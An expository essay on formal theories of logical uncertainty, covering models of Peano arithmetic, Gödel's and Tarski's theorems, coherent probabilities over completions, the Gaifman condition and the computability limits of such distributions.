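# Provability and truth in formal theories of logical uncertainty

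## What a probability for a mathematical sentence could measure

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. A person can know the definition of π and all the rules of arithmetic and still not know the 10^100th decimal digit of π, because nobody has the computing power to compute it. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, even though nothing about the digit is random. Mathematicians do the same with other questions. For example, before testing a very large number N for divisibility, they can reasonably give it a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime. A theory of logical uncertainty is meant to determine which of these probabilities are reasonable and how a reasoner should revise them as proofs and computations come in.

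A probability for a digit of π is fairly clearly about the digit that a long enough computation would print. It is much less clear what the probability is about for other sentences, such as Con(PA). This sentence states that Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers, is consistent, meaning that no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

If PA is consistent, the right probability for Con(PA) depends on what the probability measures. If it measures how likely PA is to prove Con(PA), it should be 0, by a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If it only has to be consistent with PA and the laws of logic and probability, it can be any number from 0 to 1. If it measures whether Con(PA) is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, only 1 is fully accurate, because Con(PA) is true of them. A probability of 0.7 is therefore 0.7 too high on the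 first reading, acceptable on the second, and 0.3 too low on the third. The three answers differ because of what the axioms of PA do and do not determine.

### Peano arithmetic and its models

*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Hetzl, 2026) starts from a short list of axioms called Robinson arithmetic, or Q, in which s(x) is the successor of x, the next number.

- s(x) ≠ 0
- if s(x) = s(y), then x = y
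- if x ≠ 0, then x = s(y) for some y
- x + 0 = x, and x + s(y) = s(x + y)
- x · 0 = 0, and x · s(y) = (x · y) + x
- x ≤ y exactly when z + x = y for some z

PA adds an induction axiom for every formula φ(x): if φ(0) holds, and φ(s(x)) holds whenever φ(x) does, then φ(x) holds for all x.

A model of a set of axioms is any collection of objects, with operations to match the symbols, in which all the axioms are true. The standard model is the ordinary natural numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication, and true arithmetic is the set of all sentences that hold in it. The standard model is not the only one. Q, for example, has a model with just two extra elements, a and b, each of which is its own successor, where a + 0 = a but 0 + a = b. Induction rules out this model because 0 is not its own successor, and if x is not its own successor then neither is s(x), so PA proves that nothing is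 its own successor.

Induction does not rule out all extra elements, though. We can prove this using compactness, the principle that a set of first-order sentences has a model whenever each of its finite subsets has one. (Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the sentences, and a set that yields no contradiction has a model, by Gödel's completeness theorem.) We add to PA a new constant c and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, and so on. Any finite number of these axioms hold in the standard model if c names a big enough number. So by compactness, all of them hold together in some model of PA, where c names an object larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call such a model nonstandard.

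The nonstandard model begins with the ordinary numbers. The element c has a successor and a predecessor, and so do those, so c belongs to a chain that runs without end in both directions, like the integers. The element 2c lies beyond c + n for every ordinary n, so it belongs to a later chain. Either c or c + 1 is even, and half of that even element belongs to an earlier chain. In a countable nonstandard model, the chains are ordered like the rational numbers. As *Tennenbaum's Theorem* recounts, Tennenbaum showed in 1959 that no countable nonstandard model of PA is computable, however one numbers its elements.

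Adding more axioms does not rule out nonstandard models. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* applies the compactness argument to all of true arithmetic and gets a model that agrees with the standard one on every sentence but has extra elements. The existence of such models is one reason some people doubt that arithmetical truth is a definite notion. This model does not affect probabilities over sentences, however. Only models that disagree with the standard one about some sentence do, and compactness alone does not produce them.

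### What a finite check can settle

Con(PA) must be written as a sentence about numbers before PA can prove or fail to prove it, so we code text as numbers. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* assigns the symbol 0 the code 1 and the symbol = the code 5, so the formula "0 = 0" becomes 2^1 · 3^5 · 5^1 = 2430. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it gets a number too. A computer can check line by line whether n codes a PA-proof of a given formula, and a formula of arithmetic expresses this condition. Con(PA) is then the sentence "for all n, n does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1".

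Logicians sort sentences into levels by the number and order of the unbounded quantifiers ("for all", "there is") in front of the checkable part R. This section uses only the first two levels.

| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is an n with R(n) | A given program halts at some step n |
| Π1 | for all n, R(n) | Con(PA) |
| Π2 | for all m there is an n with R(m,n) | Goodstein's theorem: the Goodstein sequence that starts at m reaches 0 at some step n |
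| Σ2 | there is an m such that for all n, R(m,n) | Some Goodstein sequence never reaches 0 |

(A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also in powers of 2. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the next changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. The numbers usually grow rapidly for a very long time before they come down.) The negation of a Π1 sentence is Σ1, and the negation of a Π2 sentence is Σ2.

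PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, a property called Σ1-completeness. Hetzl proves that Q, which has no induction, already has this property. If "there is an n with R(n)" is true, then R(k) is true for some particular number k, and it is enough to prove R(k). In the strict definition, every quantifier in R has an explicit upper limit, so R(k) reduces to finitely many facts about particular numbers.

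Q can prove all of those facts. It proves every correct sum and product by applying the recursive axioms repeatedly, so that 2 + 2 becomes s(2 + 1), then s(s(2 + 0)), then 4. It proves that two different numbers differ by removing successors from both until one side is 0 and the other is not. For each particular number n, it proves that x ≤ n holds exactly when x = 0 or x = 1 or ... or x = n, which reduces "for all x ≤ n" to a finite list of cases. From these facts Q proves R(k), and from R(k) it proves the original sentence.

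*Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, a dialogue on nonstandard models, argues that a program that actually halts at step 97 also halts at step 97 in every model of PA, because every model contains the ordinary numbers.

Now take a Π1 sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute. It must be true. If it were false, its negation would be a true Σ1 sentence, PA would prove that negation, and PA would have refuted the sentence after all. So anyone who learns that PA leaves a Π1 sentence open thereby learns that the sentence is true. (For a Σ1 sentence it is the reverse: if PA leaves it open, it is false.)

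This argument fails for Π2 sentences. If "for all m there is an n with R(m,n)" is false, then some m has no matching n, and no finite check can confirm that. PA may well be unable to refute the false sentence. Giving an actual example requires Gödel's theorems.

### Gödel's theorems and a "proof" that is no proof

Both theorems use the diagonal lemma. For any property A that a formula can express, let F(x) be the formula "substituting x into the formula with code x gives a sentence with property A", and let G be the sentence you get by substituting F's code into F. Then G holds exactly when G has property A, and theories as weak as Q prove this equivalence.

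**First incompleteness theorem.** If a theory T is consistent, contains Q, and has axioms that a computer can recognise, then there is a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes.

*Proof idea.* Applying the diagonal lemma to "has no proof in T" gives a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "G has no proof in T". If T proved G, then "G has a proof in T" would be a true Σ1 sentence, so T would prove it too. T would then also prove the negation of G, making T inconsistent. If T proved the negation of G, it would prove the false Σ1 sentence "G has a proof in T", which cannot happen if T is Σ1-sound, meaning that all its Σ1 theorems are true.

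That argument needs Σ1-soundness for its last step. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a cleverer sentence for which plain consistency is enough.

**Second incompleteness theorem.** If T is consistent, has recognisable axioms, and contains a modest amount of induction (PA has more than enough), then T does not prove Con(T).

The idea of the proof is that T can formalise the step from "T is consistent" to "T does not prove G", which uses only elementary reasoning about finite strings. So T proves "if Con(T), then G has no proof in T", which by the choice of G amounts to "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

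So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). If it is Σ1-sound, it does not refute Con(PA) either, because "some n codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1" would then be a false Σ1 theorem. One reason to believe that PA is consistent is that its axioms look true. Another is the consistency proof that Gerhard Gentzen gave in the 1930s, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes, uses a form of induction that goes beyond PA. From here on I will assume that PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths about the ordinary numbers.

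Since PA does not prove Con(PA), adding "PA is inconsistent" to the axioms of PA gives a consistent theory, which therefore has a model. In that model, some element e satisfies the formula "e codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1". This e must be nonstandard, meaning larger than every ordinary number, because for each ordinary n a finite check shows that n codes no such proof, and PA proves the result of that check. The "proof" that e codes has a nonstandard number of lines, so nobody could write it out or read a contradiction off it.

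The same thing happens with programs. A program that searches through all PA-proofs and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 actually runs forever, but in this model it halts at a nonstandard step. The theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but it is what Gödel called ω-inconsistent. It proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, but it also proves for each particular number (0, 1, 2, and so on) that it does not code such a proof.

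This also supplies the missing Π2 example, the sentence "for every m, there is a PA-proof of 0 = 1 with more than m lines". Any such proof can be padded by repeating lines, so PA proves this sentence equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". PA therefore neither proves nor refutes it, and it is false. Although it is written in Π2 form, this sentence is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence. But Goodstein's theorem also has Π2 form, and it is true, though Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove it. So the fact that PA leaves a Π2 sentence open does not by itself indicate whether the sentence is true.

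How much the three readings differ depends on the class of sentence. A Σ1 sentence is true exactly when PA proves it, and a Π1 sentence is true exactly when it is consistent with PA. From Π2 upwards, truth is equivalent to neither provability in PA nor consistency with it.

### No formula for truth

If truth and provability differ, a probability could be designed to measure truth directly. The main obstacle is Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem, by which no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic.

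Suppose a formula True(x) held for the code of a sentence exactly when that sentence is true. The diagonal lemma, applied to "not True(x)", gives a sentence L that is true exactly when True(x) fails for the code of L. But by assumption True(x) holds for the code of L exactly when L is true, so L would be true exactly when it is not.

Provability in PA, unlike truth, can be defined by a formula of arithmetic, so the provable sentences and the true ones cannot be the same set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel first discovered incompleteness in roughly this way, then found a version that avoids the notion of truth, which many philosophers around him in Vienna distrusted.

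The assignment that gives probability 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one is well defined, but by the theorem, no formula of arithmetic describes it. Formulas of arithmetic can describe any assignment that a program computes or approaches in the limit by revising its guesses forever. So no program computes the true-or-false assignment or converges to it.

### Coherent probabilities and logical omniscience

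The second reading, consistency with PA, has a precise form. Yuan calls an assignment P of probabilities to sentences coherent if it meets three conditions:

- P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a sentence that is trivially true
- logically equivalent sentences get the same probability
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ)

P is coherent with PA if it also assigns probability 1 to every axiom of PA. These conditions imply the familiar rules of probability. Substituting ⊤ for φ in the third condition gives P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1, and if φ implies ψ, then P(φ) is at most P(ψ).

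The probability of a sentence φ cannot be the chance that PA proves φ, because the probabilities of φ and its negation must add up to 1. Con(PA) and its negation would both get 0, since PA proves neither. The chance that PA proves φ is a valid probability, but it is the probability of the sentence "PA proves φ", not of φ.

An assignment is coherent exactly when it comes from a probability measure over models of PA, with P(φ) as the probability that φ holds in a randomly drawn model. Yuan credits this description to the logician Haim Gaifman. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) use completions of PA instead of models. A completion is a consistent extension that proves or disproves every sentence. One way to construct a completion is to go through all sentences in order, adding each sentence if it is consistent with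 PA and everything added so far, and its negation if not. No algorithm can carry out this construction.

Coherence allows any probability p for Con(PA), because we can put weight p on a completion of PA that contains Con(PA) and weight 1 − p on one that contains its negation. This is coherent even though PA proves every instance "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", which gives each instance probability 1. Coherence alone does not tie the probability of a "for all" sentence to the limit of its instances. The Gaifman condition adds that requirement, and would force Con(PA) to have probability 1.

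A coherent reasoner can also learn that PA is consistent. Conditioning on Con(PA) rules out all the models with a nonstandard "proof" of 0 = 1. But PA plus Con(PA) is a new theory with recognisable axioms, so the second incompleteness theorem applies to it too, and conditioning on Con(PA) leaves the new theory's consistency unsettled. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes the same regress for set theory, where adding the consistency statement gives a stronger theory that needs a consistency statement of its own.

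The bigger problem with coherence is that it requires too much. Every theorem of PA holds in every model of PA, so a coherent reasoner gives every theorem probability 1 from the start, however long its shortest proof is. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, PA proves that 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same is true of the 10^100th digit. Coherence with PA allows only 0 or 1 as the probability of each candidate digit, which excludes the sensible answer of 1/10.

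A reasoner may be uncertain about the digit because it lacks the computing time to work out what PA already settles. It may also be uncertain about Con(PA), which no amount of computing time spent on proofs from PA would settle. Coherent probabilities can represent only the second kind of uncertainty, but a bounded reasoner has both.

The three readings also agree on the digit, because PA proves which digit it is, only that digit is consistent with PA, and that digit is the true one. A method could get every digit of π right, given enough time, and still give Con(PA) any probability.

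## 1956–1982: Probabilities over models of arithmetic

### Putnam's two demands

Probabilities over models of arithmetic came out of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's project to build an inductive logic for science, a system for working out how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. Carnap called this strength the degree of confirmation and calculated it from a probability assignment over the sentences of a formal language. The language was simple. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, describe it as having names for objects, finitely many one-place predicates such as "is red", and no quantifiers.

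Putnam's *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages* (1956) addressed the common complaint that the languages for which degree of confirmation had been defined were far too simple for empirical science as a whole. A few years later, in a radio talk quoted in Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam said that a successful inductive logic would be a design for a "learning machine", a computer that extrapolates regularities from data.

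In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) turn these remarks into two requirements. The language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which they take to require at least the language of arithmetic. The probabilities should also be accessible, ideally computable by a program and at least definable by a formula of arithmetic.

Putnam showed in 1963 that accessibility limits what a probability function can learn, even in a simple language. Suppose a program computes P, and we use P to predict whether each object in a sequence is red. We can build a sequence that P fails to predict. If P gives "the next object is red" a probability above 1/2, we make the next object some other colour, and otherwise we make it red. P then never gives the actual outcome (red or not red) a probability above 1/2, no matter how many objects have been observed.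 But the sequence is computable, because we produced it by running the program for P. So no computable P learns every computable pattern.

Carnap was not troubled by Putnam's odder patterns. He replied that no physicist would seriously consider a law that the objects in prime-numbered positions are red. This reply limits which patterns a learner needs to find, but it does not help with arithmetic, where there are many hypotheses of interest that no short-range pattern captures.

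### Probabilities for every sentence of a language

Haim Gaifman worked as Carnap's research assistant for a year, but had already planned a different approach. Carnap started from simple sentences and strict symmetry rules. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, instead studied arbitrary probabilities on all the sentences of a first-order language, including those with quantifiers. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended this work in 1966 to a logic with infinitely long sentences. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, credits all three with giving probability a model theory, in which consistency and consequence have definitions analogous to those in ordinary logic.

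Gaifman and Snir added arithmetic. Their language contains the usual symbols for numbers, addition and multiplication, plus finitely many empirical symbols. For example, H(n) might mean that toss n of a coin lands heads. A world settles what the empirical symbols apply to, so here a world is an infinite sequence of heads and tails. Every world contains exactly the ordinary numbers, with ordinary addition and multiplication. A probability P on this language has to satisfy four axioms:

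- sentences that are true in the same worlds get the same probability
- a sentence that is true in every world gets probability 1
- if no world makes both φ and ψ true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ)
- P(there is an n with φ(n)) is the limit, as k grows, of P(φ(0) or φ(1) or ... or φ(k))

The last axiom appeared in the 1964 paper, and Scott and Krauss named it the Gaifman condition. Taking negations gives the version for "for all" sentences, in which P(for all n, φ(n)) is the limit of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and ... and φ(k)) as k grows. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) extends both versions to higher-order logic.

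For a fair coin, the chance of at least one head in the first k tosses is 1 − 1/2^k, so the Gaifman condition gives "some toss lands heads" probability 1. It also gives probability 1 to "some toss after toss m lands heads", for each m. Applying the condition again, over all m, shows that "heads comes up infinitely often" has probability 1. Gaifman and Snir prove that, under this condition, the probabilities of quantifier-free sentences always determine the probabilities of all other sentences.

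Under one of Carnap's rules, if r of the first s objects are red, the next is red with probability (r + 1)/(s + 2). The first k objects are then all red with probability 1/2 · 2/3 · ... · k/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1), which tends to 0. So "all objects are red" has probability 0, and observing more red objects cannot raise it. In *Probability and Statistics*, Gaifman considers this a serious fault in Carnap's system, since people can confirm generalisations. But the fault comes from Carnap's choice of P, and other choices that satisfy the Gaifman condition avoid it.

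### From coherent probabilities to measures

In Gaifman and Snir's framework, arithmetic sentences have the same truth values in every world. To represent uncertainty about arithmetic, we need models that differ in which arithmetic sentences are true, so we return to coherent distributions over PA. The proof that these distributions correspond to probability measures over completions of PA also shows why the Gaifman condition is a separate requirement.

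Let [φ] be the set of completions that contain φ. Any probability measure over completions yields a coherent distribution if we let P(φ) be the measure of [φ]. Conversely, a coherent P gives each set [φ] the weight P(φ). Coherence ensures that these weights add up correctly when we split a set into finitely many parts. A probability measure has to be countably additive, so the weights must also add up when we split a set into countably many parts.

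Suppose that [φ] splits into non-overlapping parts [ψ0], [ψ1], [ψ2], .... Every completion that contains φ contains one of the ψ's, so no model of PA makes φ true and all the ψ's false. By compactness, the same holds for some finite set of the ψ's. The corresponding parts cover all of [φ], so the remaining parts are empty. The infinite sum of weights therefore reduces to a finite one, which equals the weight of [φ] by coherence. Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result in measure theory, then extends the weights to more complicated sets of completions.

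Every coherent distribution is countably additive over completions, whether or not it satisfies the Gaifman condition. The condition can fail because "there is an n with φ(n)" can be true in a nonstandard model even when φ is true of no ordinary number there. The set [there is an n with φ(n)] can therefore be larger than the union of [φ(0)], [φ(1)], [φ(2)] and so on.

### What happens to a probability of 0.7

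Let P be coherent over PA with P(Con(PA)) = 0.7. Each instance "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is a theorem of PA, so P assigns probability 1 to the conjunction of any finite number of instances. The Gaifman condition requires P(Con(PA)) to equal the limit of these probabilities, which is 1, so P violates it.

The missing 0.3 is the probability assigned to completions that contain "PA is inconsistent". Every model of such a completion has a nonstandard "proof" of 0 = 1. The Gaifman condition removes this probability by requiring that if "there is an n with φ(n)" has positive probability, then nearly all of that probability comes from cases where φ holds for some number in a finite list of ordinary numbers.

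A reasoner who gives the consistency of PA probability 0.7 and then checks a billion numbers without finding a proof of 0 = 1 is still at 0.7, because the result of each check already had probability 1. By contrast, each confirming toss can raise the probability of a generalisation about coin tosses that starts with a fair-sized prior. More generally, Gaifman and Snir prove for their worlds that, as the results of all the empirical tests come in, the probability of any hypothesis converges, with probability 1, to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. The proof requires tests that can distinguish any two worlds. Checks on ordinary numbers cannot distinguish two models of PA, because both models contain those numbers and agree about them.

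### The condition leaves only truth

Adding the Gaifman condition to coherence over PA excludes nonstandard "proofs", but it also removes all uncertainty, even about hard questions.

**Theorem.** If P is coherent over PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition, then P(φ) = 1 for every sentence φ true in the standard model, and P(φ) = 0 for every sentence φ false in it.

*Proof.* Every sentence is logically equivalent to one with all its quantifiers in front, so we can use induction on the number of quantifiers.

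If φ has no quantifiers, it is a combination of particular equations and inequalities, such as 2 + 2 = 4. PA proves every such φ that is true and refutes every one that is false, so a coherent probability assignment must give φ probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

Now let φ be "there is an n with ψ(n)", and suppose that P gives every instance ψ(k) the right value.

- If φ is true, then ψ(k) is true for some k, so P(ψ(k)) = 1. Since ψ(k) implies φ, coherence gives P(φ) = 1.
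- If φ is false, then every ψ(k) is false and has probability 0. The probability of "ψ(0) or ... or ψ(k)" is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 0. The limit is also 0, and the Gaifman condition gives P(φ) = 0.

If φ is "for all n, ψ(n)", its negation is "there is an n with not ψ(n)". The argument just given applies to the negation, and P(φ) is 1 minus its probability. ∎

The proof uses the Gaifman condition only for false "there is" sentences or, equivalently, true "for all" sentences. It uses very little of PA. Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker theory, also settles every quantifier-free sentence, so any distribution that is coherent over it and satisfies the condition must match the truth.

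The Gaifman condition gives Goodstein's theorem probability 1, even though PA does not prove it. For each starting number m, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence from m reaches 0, since that is a true Σ1 sentence. Each case therefore has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does the whole theorem. A reasoner that satisfies the condition would be certain of every truth of arithmetic from the start.

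Mercier and colleagues prove the same theorem, with two slips that don't affect it. Their additivity condition has a product, P(φ) · P(ψ), where it should have a sum. They also begin the induction at Σ1 sentences, relying on the fact that PA proves every true one. But PA cannot refute some of the false ones, such as "PA is inconsistent", and these require the Gaifman condition just as the higher levels do.

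P therefore assigns 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one, and by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment. A formula cannot even approximate P to within 1/4, because it would then separate the true sentences from the false ones. The same difficulty appears in the Gaifman condition, which takes a limit for each quantifier. Sentences can have any number of quantifiers, so no fixed number of limits is enough to compute all the probabilities.

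### Gaifman and Snir's reply

Gaifman and Snir knew that no formula of arithmetic can define any of their probabilities on the whole language. All their worlds share the standard model, so every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every falsehood gets 0, and a formula defining P would again define truth. They therefore use a weaker notion and call P definable if a formula of arithmetic defines its values on the elementary empirical sentences, which are combinations of simple statements such as "toss 5 lands heads and toss 8 does not". These values determine all the others, so they seem a reasonable measure of how complicated P is. Under this definition, the fair coin is definable, and even computable.

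Gaifman and Snir used this definition to study the tradeoff that Putnam had noticed. They call a probability dogmatic about a consistent hypothesis if it gives that hypothesis probability 0, because no evidence of positive probability can then raise it. Their theorems show that for any definable P there is a less dogmatic one, which gives positive probability to every consistent sentence in a wider class, but its definition must be more complicated. Mercier and colleagues describe the tradeoff that Gaifman credits to Putnam as one between the expressive power of the language and the complexity of the probabilities. In Gaifman's own account, the extra complexity makes P more open-minded, meaning that evidence could confirm a wider range of hypotheses.

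Mercier and colleagues object that the reply gives up the rich language, which was the purpose of the exercise. The elementary empirical sentences contain no arithmetic except names for numbers. A definable probability in this sense represents beliefs about things such as coin tosses. Nobody can extend the definition to the full language, because that would define truth.

They also consider a compromise, defining P on the empirical sentences plus the arithmetical sentences with at most some fixed number of quantifier alternations. This is possible because, for any such number, a formula of arithmetic can define truth for those arithmetical sentences. They reject the compromise because the definitions become more complicated as the number grows, and a computable P could cover only the arithmetical sentences whose quantifiers all have explicit upper limits.

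How much the objection matters depends on what the probabilities are for. A statistician who wants to know whether a coin is fair can reasonably treat arithmetic as settled, and Gaifman and Snir's definition seems fine to me for that purpose. It does not help with logical uncertainty, where the arithmetical sentences are themselves in doubt. Gaifman used a different framework for that problem in a 2004 paper, replacing ordinary logical consequence with a restricted version suited to a reasoner with limited resources. The paper deals with claims such as "2^400 − 593 is prime", which a probabilistic test can support with probability at least 1 − 2^−40.

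### Does a fixed domain already imply the condition?

The Gaifman condition causes a lot of trouble, but Mercier and colleagues argue that dropping it and keeping the other axioms would change nothing as long as every world has the same domain, the ordinary natural numbers. In such worlds, "there is an n with φ(n)" is true exactly when at least one of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … is true. The set of worlds where the sentence is true is therefore the union of the sets where its instances are true. From this, Mercier and colleagues infer that the sentence's probability is the limit of the probabilities of the disjunctions φ(0) ∨ … ∨ φ(k) as k grows.

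The inference needs P to be countably additive over worlds. The argument for this relies on a result of Gaifman and Snir that assumes the Gaifman condition among its axioms. Without that condition, countable additivity can fail, as the following example shows.

Let R be an empirical predicate, and let w_n be the world in which R is true of n and of no other number. Using what logicians call a nonprincipal ultrafilter, we can label every set of numbers large or small so that

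- exactly one of any set and its complement is large
- the overlap of two large sets is large
- any set that contains a large set is large
- every finite set is small

Let P(φ) be 1 if the set of numbers n for which φ is true in w_n is large, and 0 otherwise. P satisfies all the axioms except the Gaifman condition. "There is an n with R(n)" is true in every w_n, so it has probability 1. But for every k, "R(0) or ... or R(k)" is true only in the finitely many worlds w_0 to w_k, so it has probability 0. The limit of these probabilities as k grows is therefore 0, while the Gaifman condition requires it to be 1.

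The gap does not matter for pure arithmetic. If every world contains the standard model, every arithmetical truth is true in all worlds, and the axiom about such sentences gives it probability 1 without the Gaifman condition. So Mercier and colleagues are still right that a definable distribution over arithmetic has to give up both the fixed domain and the Gaifman condition.

### Axioms about provability

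Their replacement axioms depend only on what PA proves. If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1, and if PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ). (They allow PA to have extra empirical symbols, which makes no difference here.) These axioms again require only coherence over PA, so nonstandard models can have positive probability and P(Con(PA)) can be 0.7.

These axioms do allow definable distributions. The simplest gives probability 1 to the sentences of one completion of PA and 0 to the rest. No program can print a completion, but a program can approach one by guessing, along lines that Solomon Feferman worked out in 1960. At stage s, the program goes through the first s sentences in order. It accepts each sentence unless s steps of proof search find a refutation of it from PA and the sentences accepted before it, in which case it accepts the negation.

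The guess about the first sentence changes at most once, from acceptance to rejection. After it settles, the guess about the second sentence changes at most once more, and so on. The guesses about the first n sentences therefore change at most 2^n − 1 times, and the final answers form a completion. Distributions that a program can approach in this way are called limit-computable, or Δ2. The program never indicates that an answer is final. No other program can compute, for each n, a stage by which the first n answers have settled, because the two programs together could then print the completion.

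Conditioning cannot change a distribution whose only values are 0 and 1, so Mercier and colleagues mix several completions. To get P(Con(PA)) = 0.7, we can run the guessing program once from PA plus Con(PA) and once from PA plus "PA is inconsistent", and weight the results 0.7 and 0.3. The mixture is coherent and limit-computable. Conditioning on Con(PA) removes the second completion, which leaves only one and therefore no uncertainty. Mixing more completions can leave some uncertainty after conditioning. Mercier and colleagues start their completions from different combinations of empirical statements, so that observations can favour one completion over another.

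They object that, at any finite stage, a limit-computable probability gives no guarantee that the current guess is close to the final value, or even any indication of whether it is too high or too low. They compare this with statistical methods that are only reliable for large samples. Scientists can use those methods sensibly because they know something about how fast the error shrinks, but nothing similar is available here. I think this is a good argument against a reasoner that needs the final values to act. It would not count against one whose current guesses were good by some other standard, but the construction above provides no such standard, because at an early stage it accepts any sentence it has not yet refuted.

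### No computable distribution is coherent over PA

Mercier and colleagues also prove that limit-computability is the best that a coherent distribution can achieve, by turning a computable P into a computable completion of PA. In their conclusion, they say something close to a simpler argument, that computing P would reveal which sentences are theorems because a coherent P gives every theorem probability 1. This argument fails because P may also give probability 1 to sentences that PA does not prove, such as Con(PA).

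Suppose a program computes P, meaning it can approximate P(φ) as closely as we like for any sentence φ. We list the sentences of arithmetic as φ0, φ1, φ2, … and go through them in order, choosing each sentence or its negation so that the conjunction of all our choices so far has probability above 0.

1. Let C be the conjunction of the choices so far, with P(C) > 0. At the start, C is a trivial truth with probability 1.
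2. For the next sentence φ, coherence gives P(C) = P(C and φ) + P(C and not φ), so at least one of the two terms is positive.
3. Compute closer and closer approximations to both terms until one of them is certainly above 0. Choose φ or "not φ" accordingly, add it to C, and go on to the next sentence.

The third step needs care because no finite approximation can show that a probability is exactly 0. Suppose P(C and φ) = 0 and P(C and not φ) = 0.3. An approximation to the second term with an error of at most 0.1 is at least 0.2, which shows that the second term is positive. The program then chooses "not φ" without determining whether the first term is 0.

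The resulting choices cover every sentence. They are consistent with PA, since if PA refuted some finite number of them, their conjunction would have probability 0. They also include every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and the program never chooses it. The choices therefore form a completion of PA, and a program can list them in order and so decide which sentences belong to it. But a completion that a program can decide is a consistent theory with recognisable axioms that contains Q and settles every sentence. Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem rules that out, so P cannot be computable. ∎

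No program can even produce guaranteed bounds that converge to the true probabilities from one side. Suppose a program produced lower bounds that rise towards P(φ) for every sentence φ. It would also produce lower bounds for P(not φ), and subtracting these from 1 gives upper bounds that fall towards P(φ). With converging bounds from both sides, the program would compute P after all. The same argument works for upper bounds.

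A computable reasoner therefore has to violate coherence over PA somewhere, whatever it believes about nonstandard models. Mercier and colleagues suggest weakening logical omniscience, the demand that a reasoner know every theorem in advance. For example, one might require only that a reasoner who has learned both A and "if A then B" give B probability 1. They leave open how to build such a distribution. Logical inductors, introduced in 2016, have computable probabilities at every stage and become coherent only in the limit.

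## 2012–2013: Limits on learning true generalisations

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It is a Π1 sentence, because a program can check each even number. If a reasoner checks one even number after another and never finds an exception, its confidence in the conjecture should presumably grow and, if the conjecture is true, approach certainty as the checks go on forever. This expectation concerns only the limit, since no finite number of checks is conclusive. Pólya's conjecture, for example, is that for any n > 1, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeats). It holds up to n = 906,150,256 and fails at the next number.

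A coherent distribution over PA gives every true case probability 1 from the start, so representing this kind of learning requires probabilities that change over time. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) defines an approximation scheme as a program that takes a stage n and a sentence φ and outputs a guess p_n(φ) between 0 and 1. If the guesses converge for every sentence, their limits form an assignment P. Ideally, P(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ.

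### A prior that can confirm generalisations

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther look for a prior (the probabilities a reasoner starts with) that allows learning from cases. One example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If the prior makes each raven black with probability 1/2, independently of the others, then even after a million black ravens the next one still has probability 1/2 of being black. The hypothesis that all of infinitely many ravens are black stays at probability 0, as it would under Carnap's rule.

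To see what a better prior needs, take any generalisation "for all n, φ(n)". It implies each of its cases, so its probability after the first k + 1 cases have come out true is

P(for all n, φ(n)) / P(φ(0) and φ(1) and ... and φ(k)).

This ratio tends to 1 exactly when the numerator is positive and the denominator falls to the numerator's value as k grows. The Gaifman condition guarantees that the denominator falls to this value. A positive numerator is a separate requirement, which Hutter and colleagues name after the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. Cournot's principle is that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is zero, so anything possible should get a positive probability.

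The Gaifman condition conflicts with another property we might want, that every sentence with a model gets positive probability. For example, the conjunction of the axioms of Robinson arithmetic and "PA is inconsistent" has a model, but under the Gaifman condition its probability is 0.

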